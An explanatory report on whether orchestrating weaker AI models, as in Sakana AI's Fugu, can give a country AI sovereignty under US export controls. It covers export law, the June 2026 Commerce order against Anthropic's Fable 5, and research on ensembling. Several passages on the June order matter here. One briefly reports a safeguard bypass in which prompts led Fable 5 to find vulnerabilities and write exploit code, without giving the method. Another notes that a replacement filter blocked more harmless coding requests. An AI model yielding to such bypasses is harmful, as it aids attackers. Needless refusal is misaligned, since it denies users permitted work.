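# Can combining weaker AI models give a country AI sovereignty when frontier models are export-controlled?

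## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

On 22 June 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra, a system that answers requests by dividing the work among other companies' AI models. The company said in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, that Fugu Ultra stands "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two leading models from the American developer Anthropic, "without the risk of export controls". An export control is a legal restriction on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Ten days before the release, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026) and had restored Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models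 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Sakana AI also argued that a nation is vulnerable if it runs its infrastructure, finance or government on one company's models, because a change of policy abroad can end access overnight. It said the models inside Fugu are "entirely swappable", so the system "dynamically routes around the disruption" if one provider restricts access. The company called the result the "realistic, resilient blueprint required for AI sovereignty". In the Japanese half of the same announcement, the company says more mildly that it hopes to show a realistic and dependable option that supports AI sovereignty. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) introduces the possible geopolitical consequences with the words "more speculatively".

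Calling the approach a "blueprint" implies that others can build from it. If the claim is right, the approach should work for the Indonesian or Canadian government as well as for one company's customers in Japan.

### The terms

A language model is a program that produces text or code. Its abilities are stored in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Everyone else depends on someone who can run it, and most questions about sovereignty arise from that dependence.

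A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set keeps changing. In June, Sakana AI compared itself with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. By September, when it published *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), it emphasized doing without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A claim to match the frontier therefore needs a date, because a country that matched it in June may not match it in December.

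The developer of a proprietary model does not publicly release its weights, the parameters learned in training. Other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An open-weight model has weights that people can download and run on their own machines. The label does not depend on the developer's nationality. For example, Nemotron, a family of open-weight models that Sakana AI has been adding to Fugu, comes from the American chip company NVIDIA.

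A domestic model is one trained, or substantially further trained, by an organisation in the country that relies on it. Sakana AI makes its Namazu model by further training open-weight models for Japanese language, culture and business. It is also starting work on a model family with the working name Sawara, which it will train from scratch, and expects to release a small first version in spring 2027 if the work goes well (Sakana AI, 2026). Both count as domestic in Japan, although Namazu is built on other developers' weights. A domestic model can be proprietary or open-weight. The label also depends on the country, so GPT-5.5 is domestic in the United States but foreign in Japan.

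A model pool is the set of models that a combined system can call, and a worker is any model in the pool that does part or all of a task. An orchestrator is a program or model that decides which workers to call, what instructions to give them, and how to use their answers. The simplest orchestrators only do routing, which means sending each task, or each step of it, to one chosen worker. A more elaborate orchestrator might have one worker draft a computer program, have another check it, and build the final answer from both workers' output. In Fugu, the orchestrator is itself a language model.

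Combining models in this sense leaves each model unchanged. Engineers can also merge models by averaging their weights or joining their layers, but Sakana AI notes that this requires access to the parameters. An orchestrator needs only the models' answers, so it can use proprietary models as readily as open-weight ones. Proponents hope that several worker models, each weaker than a frontier model that a country cannot get, might together do what that model does.

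Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. Fugu Ultra plans workflows of up to five steps, and each step runs a worker, so it can use far more inference compute on one question than a single model answering directly would.

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain, run and govern the AI it depends on without another state or company being able to stop it. Many people use the term differently, and Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) compares defining it to "trying to nail jelly to a wall". One difference the paper points out is directly relevant to Fugu. Companies often use the term to mean operational control: running AI on their own premises, keeping hold of their data and avoiding dependence on a vendor. Governments usually mean the nation's position towards other nations. Sakana AI's argument refers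 to "an organization or a nation" without separating the two. A firm that can quickly change vendors may have solved its own problem even if its country still buys all its AI from companies in the same foreign state.

### Four conditions

The claim holds for a particular country only if four things are true. The combined system must perform about as well as the restricted model on the tasks that matter to that country. Its components must stay available. There must be enough computing power to run the system. And having it must give the country the control that "sovereignty" refers to. Strong performance, for example, does not make up for losing access to the components.

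Performance seems the easiest to check, because Sakana AI published scores on engineering, scientific and reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. But the claim also depends on which tasks are "the tasks that matter". A ministry that wanted Mythos to find flaws in its power grid's software would learn little from a tie on graduate-level science questions. A system could match a frontier model on most tasks and still fall short on the few the ministry needed it for.

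Availability applies to every component, including the orchestrator. Sakana AI states on its product page, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, that it does not yet offer Fugu in the European Union or the wider European Economic Area because it is still working on compliance with European rules. For France, then, Fugu is another foreign service that may or may not be on sale. France could still follow the blueprint, but it would need its own orchestrator or one it could download.

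How much a country must do to meet the computing condition depends on which models are in the pool. When the workers are proprietary models, their providers' data centres do most of the computing, and the customer buys the model and the computing power together. With open-weight workers, the country has to arrange the computing power separately. The weights may be free, but somebody has to supply the chips and electricity, and a country that rents these from a foreign cloud company depends on that company instead of on a model provider.

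Control is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on which threats a country wants protection from and whether it wants to change the system as well as use it. A government might have reliable access to an excellent service but still not govern it, in the sense defined above, because it cannot inspect the service, correct it or decide who else may use it.

### Three kinds of pool

For a country worried about export controls, the models that can be combined fall into three groups: foreign proprietary models that are still on sale, open-weight models from any country, and domestic models. Advocates and critics of combined models often call all of these "other models" without distinguishing them. The workers Sakana AI named for Fugu Ultra in June were all proprietary American models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sakana AI had not yet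 added open-weight models or its own, but planned to.

An example with invented numbers shows why success with foreign proprietary models proves little about the others. Suppose a restricted frontier model solves 80 tasks out of 100, and three foreign proprietary models still on sale solve 70, 68 and 66. Because the three fail on different tasks, an orchestrator that chooses well among them solves 80, matching the frontier model.

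Now the foreign government withdraws those three as well, and the country replaces them with open-weight models that solve 55, 53 and 50 tasks. In the earlier test, the orchestrator solved ten more tasks than its best worker. If the same gain carried over, the new system would solve 65. But the gain came from the workers having different weaknesses, so if the open-weight models all fail the same tasks, choosing among them gains nothing. If their weaknesses differ more than those of the proprietary models did, the gain could be larger. A country that turned to domestic models might find only one good enough to use, which would leave the orchestrator with nothing to choose between. Nobody can work out these results from the original 80, so someone has to build and test each system.

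Conversely, a strong result from open-weight models would be no reason to think that foreign companies will keep selling their proprietary ones.

Real pools often mix open-weight and proprietary models. A high score from such a pool is evidence for combining open-weight models only if those models were responsible for it. In September, Sakana AI said that the second version of Fugu Ultra "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models" and described its pool as one of "open and specialized models". This could mean that the pool contains no proprietary frontier models, or that it contains several and can do without any one of them. The second reading fits better, because the same announcement mentions "the frontier models it orchestrates". The word "specialized" does not resolve the ambiguity, since a specialised model can be proprietary or open-weight. Users cannot check which models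 produced a result, because Sakana AI does not disclose which models Fugu selects for a request.

### Resilience and independence

A combined system could protect a country by providing resilience, which means the service continues if one supplier withdraws, or independence, which means the country needs no outside supplier.

The June version of Fugu Ultra, with its three named American worker models, illustrates the difference. If Anthropic went bankrupt or doubled its prices, the orchestrator could send the work to Google's and OpenAI's models, perhaps with some loss of quality. This is resilience against the failure of a company, but a single US government order could apply to all three companies. Adding a supplier from another country would spread the risk further, but the buyer would still depend on suppliers. Open-weight models fall between the two senses. A country that has downloaded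 the weights and owns the machines can keep running its current models without anyone's permission, but it still depends on other countries for better models and probably for its next chips.

Writers on AI sovereignty make a similar distinction under various names. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls a country's sovereignty strong when its data, computing power, talent and energy for AI are all domestic, and weak when trusted allies hold some of the control. Many of these writers think full independence is out of reach. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, judge it infeasible for almost any country and recommend, among other things, that governments diversify their suppliers, which is a policy of resilience. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also treats full self-sufficiency as impossible for most countries. Stanford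 HAI's researchers say true sovereignty is the ability to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when necessary. A pool of swappable models seems to meet that standard much better than it meets Frazier's standard for strong sovereignty.

In June, Sakana AI wrote mostly about resilience, describing a "hedge", a pool of swappable parts and a route around a disruption. "Without the risk of export controls" is a stronger claim, because a hedge reduces a risk but does not remove it. Sakana AI reported that at a Tokyo symposium in October, its chief executive, David Ha, described orchestration as one of three pillars of Japan's AI sovereignty, alongside the ability to train models from scratch and further training to fit them to Japanese values. Orchestration here means combining the world's frontier models with the company's own.

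## What can export controls on AI models cut off?

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company may need a government licence to export an item the rules cover. The regulations are much older than AI services, and lawyers disagree about whether letting foreigners use a model that stays on the company's servers counts as exporting it.

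### What counts as exporting a model

Export controls apply most clearly to sending a copy of a model's weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, so a developer that copies its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt has exported them.

The definition of an export also includes releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's own country. If the regulations cover a model's weights, its developer could need a licence before letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco work with them.

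*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers, because a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers. When someone in Jakarta uses the model, only the question and the answer cross the border.

To cut off the user in Jakarta, the government has to treat remote use as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law was inadequate.

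Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against stretching the current rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who prompts a model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

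The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, training another model on its outputs. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code, which people write and can read, from its object code, the translated version that computers run and people mostly cannot read. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for access to a model. This is a good argument about the present wording, but BIS wrote that wording and could change it.

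Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves count as technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. On that theory, the government could restrict dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, it would have to show that the developer's filters did not reliably catch them.

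### A letter to one company

BIS can control a type of technology by adding it to a published list. It can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, with no period for public comment. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The government can send such a letter quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). A country that relies on a hosted American model may therefore learn of a new control only when the service stops.

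### Published weights

Open-weight models are much harder to control. Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, determines which items the rules cover, and § 734.7 excepts software already in wide public circulation. The essay in Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it for Fable 5. That seems a stretch, since Fable 5's many users never had a copy of it. The exception fits open weights far better because anyone can download them.

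The next release of an open-weight model is not guaranteed. Until a developer publishes the weights, they are unpublished technology, so the US government could in principle stop a release by sending an American company a letter the day before. Once people in other countries have copies, a licence requirement cannot delete them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s controls on strong encryption, have generally failed.

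The United States has put model weights on its control list once, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the framework concerned chips, but the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Developers would have needed a licence to export those weights to any country.

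The control exempted published weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If one company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. The government saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

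Companies had until 13 May 2025 to comply, according to the National Law Review. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS removed the text only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the framework. So the entry for model weights was still on the list, unused, when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Using that entry would not have helped much, since a control on weights does not stop people from using a hosted model.

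### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI that asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece critical of what followed.

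Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

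In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He warned of criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

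Americans lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which ten days later was one of the worker models in Fugu Ultra.

The order would have covered Sakana AI as well as its customers, because the regulations count companies incorporated outside the United States as foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their duties could extend to any system that routes prompts to a controlled model, even if no foreign user logs in to that model directly. Under such an order, an orchestrator therefore cannot legally call the restricted model on a foreign customer's behalf, though it can use other models instead.

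The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique it had reviewed was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop essentially all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a transparent process set out in statute.

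In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. Kahn reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, over which other countries had no influence.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained under export controls and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next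 day.

Anthropic trained a new safety filter for the restored Fable 5. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

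When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other partners, including international ones. Removing the licence requirement made foreign access legal again but did not oblige Anthropic to provide it.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers technology for military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay in Harvard Law Review calls it odd to use a rule about particular countries' military intelligence against every foreign national, and notes that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

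On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put similar questions to Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and whether other developers would receive such letters from Commerce. Kessler later told Congress that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was necessary.

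The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that use of a hosted model is not a release of technology. The government withdrew the controls a week later without resolving whether it had the power to impose them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's sanctions powers are an even weaker legal basis for such controls. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the law behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials".

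The weak legal case for the order gave foreign governments little protection. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks.

### New rules and bills since June

The November 2026 rule replaced the Diffusion Framework with new restrictions on chips and on remote access to them, which affect how much computing power a country can obtain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed the entry for model weights, so a private letter is the most readily available way for Commerce to restrict another model. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

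Members of Congress have proposed broader powers. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies. Neither proposal is an export control, but that may make little difference to a customer abroad, because a hosted model that its developer has to shut down becomes unavailable everywhere.

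### When the developer decides

A developer can also keep a model from foreign customers without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, arguing that its hacking ability made it too dangerous to release broadly. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* also describes it as a model that ordinary users never received. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, which is one of the two models that Sakana AI compared with Fugu Ultra.

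Developers can also attach conditions that some governments cannot accept. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry whose rules forbid foreign companies from storing its data could not have used Fable 5 even while it was on sale.

Developers may never sell some future models. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A foreign customer blocked by an export control can hope for a licence or a change of policy, but an export licence would not give access to a model that its developer keeps internal. Other countries also could not test whether a combined system matches such a model.

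### What each measure would stop

The table shows how these measures affect the three kinds of model pool, assuming the country runs its open-weight and domestic models on machines it controls, not on rented foreign ones.

| Measure | Foreign proprietary models | Open-weight models | Domestic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for remote use, as in June 2026 | Stops new and continued access. Customers have no copies to fall back on. | Does not affect copies the country already runs. | Does not affect models the country trains and runs itself. |
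| Licence requirement for unpublished weights, as in the Diffusion Framework | Stops new transfers of weights to data centres abroad. Ordinary remote use continues. | Could stop an American developer from publishing its next model. Existing copies keep working. | The Framework could have covered some large closed models trained abroad, but not published ones. |
| Domestic order to block or shut down a model, as Congress is considering | Would stop new access, continued access or both. | Could stop a new American release. Existing copies keep working. | Would not stop a model the country runs itself. |
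| Developer's own decision | Can refuse new customers or end existing service. | Can keep the next model closed, but cannot recall copies. | The developer can still withhold a model, but the country's own law applies to it. |

A domestic model built on foreign open weights, such as Sakana AI's Namazu, still depends partly on foreign developers. If they stopped publishing weights, Sakana AI would have to base the next version on an ageing model or train a new one from scratch.

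## How can several models together outperform each one?

The June order took Fable 5 off the market but left Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on sale. A combination of such models can outperform the best of them because different models solve different tasks, and because a model that fails a task once may solve it on another try. The system must then identify the right answer among the wrong ones, which is often harder than producing it.

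### More attempts and a way to check them

The simplest method, repeated sampling, needs only one model. A language model's output is partly random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A program sends the same question to the model many times and passes the answers to a verifier, which is a test, program or model that checks whether an answer is right.

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one is right is

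1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has about a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 50 independent attempts. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of answering correctly.

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is right. We can't predict from a benchmark score alone how fast coverage will grow with more attempts. A model that scores 5% might have a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so 50 attempts would cover about 92% of tasks. Or it might only ever solve the same 5% of tasks, so 50 attempts would still cover 5%.

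Coverage turns into a score only if the verifier works. A program that checks mathematical proofs accepts only valid ones, so a system can keep trying until a proof passes. Software tests are less reliable, because a wrong program can pass them. Suppose every right answer passes, and each attempt also has a probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. The first answer to pass is then right with probability

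p / (p + f)

If p and f are both 0.05, this is 50%. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. They would therefore not match a stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first try.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this problem in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of varying ability write short programs, used the tasks' ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran many more hidden tests on the programs that passed. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The models are now old, but the limit applies to any model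 with an imperfect verifier.

A language model can also serve as the verifier. *VerifiAgent* (2025) found that choosing answers this way beat majority voting with fewer attempts. A model could usefully check answers from a model of similar ability, though a stronger verifier helped more. A country that loses access to the strongest models also loses the strongest verifiers.

### Voting

Majority voting picks the most common answer, without using a verifier. It suits questions whose answer is a number or a choice from a list. It does not work directly on computer programs, because two correct programs may share almost no lines.

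Take three models that each solve 60% of tasks. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.4³ = 6.4% of tasks, so at least one succeeds on 93.6%. A system that always recognised the right answer would score 93.6%. Voting does much worse, because at least two of the three models are right on only

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of tasks. With three models that each solve 40%, at least one is right on 78.4% of tasks, but a majority is right on only 35.2%, which is worse than any of the models alone. Extra voters help when each is right more often than not, and hurt when each is usually wrong in the same way.

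The next table keeps every model at 60% and changes only which tasks they fail.

| Pattern of failures | At least one model right | At least two models right |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail on the same 40% of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Failures are independent | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| Exactly two fail on 60% of tasks, and none fails on the rest | 100% | 40% |

In the last row, the pair of models that fails changes from task to task, so each model still scores 60%. A system that always picked the right answer when at least one model gave it would solve every task. A vote would solve only 40% if the failing pair always gave the same wrong answer, and would end in a three-way tie if they gave different wrong answers. Models that make different errors can therefore do better together, but a system that cannot recognise the right answer may gain nothing or even score lower than a single model.

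### Routing, aggregation and search

A router predicts from the question alone which model will do best and calls only that one, so routing takes little compute. Even a perfect router cannot solve a task that every model would fail.

Aggregation means combining several workers' answers into one. Voting is a simple form. In a more elaborate form, a model reads the answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) did this in layers, with models in each layer working from the previous layer's answers. Its system used only open-weight models and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges which of two answers is better.

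A model that writes a new answer can be correct even when every worker was wrong, for instance by joining the sound first half of one solution to the sound second half of another. Coverage is therefore not a strict upper limit for this method, as it is for voting and routing, though the model can also discard a correct answer.

In a debate, models read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that such discussions did about as well as a single model when both were given worked examples, and better when neither was. Two common errors were the judge choosing the wrong answer and a wrong answer spreading from one model to the others. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a mathematics problem in which one model correctly answered 55. The summary for the next round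 recorded only that the models' results were inconsistent, and the model that had been right changed its answer to 28.

Tree search mixes new attempts with revisions of earlier ones. Sakana AI's version, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), scores each answer as it arrives, for example by how many tests a piece of code passes. It uses the scores to decide whether to request a new answer or an improvement to an existing one. When several models are available, it also chooses which one to ask, so one model can improve another's promising but flawed answer. Sakana AI says that frontier models combined this way substantially outperformed each model alone on hard reasoning tasks.

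In most of these methods, a programmer fixes the pattern in advance. Learned orchestration instead uses a model to choose the pattern. Developers train this model for the job, usually on tasks with known answers. Fugu uses learned orchestration.

### Merging weights

The methods so far need only the workers' answers, so they suit any of the three kinds of pool, but merging needs the models' weights. Engineers can choose by hand how to average or join the models, or they can have a program try many ways and keep the best, as Sakana AI did in its earlier work on evolutionary merging.

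Sakana AI points out that averaging usually also requires models with compatible internal structures. A country could average open-weight models or its own. An averaged model takes no more computing power to run than one of the originals, whereas the other methods usually call models several times.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Real models' errors are less independent than the worked example assumes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, using 71 models from one and 349 from the other. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for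 random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed, which makes pooling leading models less useful.

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The study's main measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often two models fail on the same question. Those shared failures limit coverage. The measure is most relevant to voting, where two models that make the same mistake outvote a third that is right.

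Shared mistakes also make verifiers less reliable. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models got marks that were too high, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. This favors using a verifier from a different developer or, better still, one that isn't a language model.

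Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, studied 23 newer models on science questions. The more accurate models tended to get the same questions right, but their errors overlapped less. Some of the overlap in correct answers is unavoidable, because if two models each solve 90% of tasks, at least 80% of all tasks must be solved by both. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5 made very similar errors despite coming from different Chinese developers, so similar errors were not limited to models from the same company.

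Labels such as "specialist" were also a poor guide to what a model did well. The researchers compared a general Llama model with two versions that other developers had further trained for physics and chemistry, and the general model did better even in those subjects. A government choosing models to combine therefore can't assume that a scientific or national model adds the strength its name suggests, and would have to test it alongside the others.

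Disagreement between models can be useful even when combining them does not raise their score. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared ten answers from one small model with two answers from each of five. Disagreement between the five models flagged doubtful answers that resampling the single model missed, even with more samples. A system could pass those answers to a person.

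### Mixing models or asking the best one again

Calling several models takes more compute than calling one, so to be worthwhile, a mixture should beat repeated attempts by its best member. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) tested this by replacing the six models' answers in the original Mixture-of-Agents method with six answers from the best of those models, while keeping the same model to write the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best model alone scored 53.1%, the mixture 59.1%, and the best model sampled six times 65.7%.

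Most of the original gain thus came from having several answers, which a single model could supply. The five weaker models added variety but lowered the average quality. Across more than 200 experiments on knowledge, code and mathematics, both quality and variety improved the result, but quality mattered more. In one test, researchers collected 30 answers from one model and then brought in a second. A second model of equal ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while one that scored about 5% lower reduced it by more than 1.5%.

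Another of their experiments shows the benefit of a varied pool. They tested three small models, one best at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics, on a mix of all three kinds of task. Resampling the best all-rounder scored 59.7%, and the best mixture of models scored 60.0%. Sending each task to the right specialist and resampling that model scored 62.7%. The researchers count this result in favour of resampling, but it also depends on having three different models and knowing which to use, and a real router would sometimes choose wrongly.

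Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, reached a different conclusion about forecasting. They had five models estimate probabilities for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company would announce a share offering by a given date. They then tried every combination of five forecasts per question that used no model more than three times. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

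Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster on its own, but removing it from the group lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

Forecasts suit mixing because a system can average them without having to recognise the right one. If the outcome y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then for any set of forecasts:

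squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 comes entirely from the models' disagreement. The mean forecast's squared error is never higher than the models' average squared error, but here it is still higher than the better model's. The models have to be close in quality for the mean forecast to beat the best of them.

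Aitchison and colleagues' five models were close in quality. But the search could not give one model the whole budget, because each was capped at three forecasts, and the researchers chose the best allocation using the same questions on which they scored it. A separate test that allowed any weighting of three models also favoured a mixture, so the finding that mixing helps is more credible than the exact size of the gain. Encouragingly for domestic models, the model with the largest share was an open-weight model with further training for the task, which organisations in many countries could make.

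Marjanović and colleagues tested larger pools drawn from 23 models. They collected five answers per question from each model and combined them by routing, by voting, or by having a model act as judge. Coverage rose as they added models, each contributing five more answers per question, but accuracy usually fell, often below that of the best model in the pool. The few pools that outperformed their best model mostly drew on a single family, such as Google's Gemma 4.

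Sampling several answers from one model improved results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the best single-model result was 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with a vote over five answers, and 36.5% when the judge chose among five.

The pools contained very unequal models, from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the judge was weaker than the best worker. A better orchestrator might have turned more of the coverage into right answers. Even so, a country would gain little from collecting every model it can still get. The results of all three studies fit a simpler policy of starting with the best available model and adding another only if it is nearly as good and fails on different tasks. The leading proprietary models of several companies might meet that condition, but much weaker models added to one strong model probably would not.

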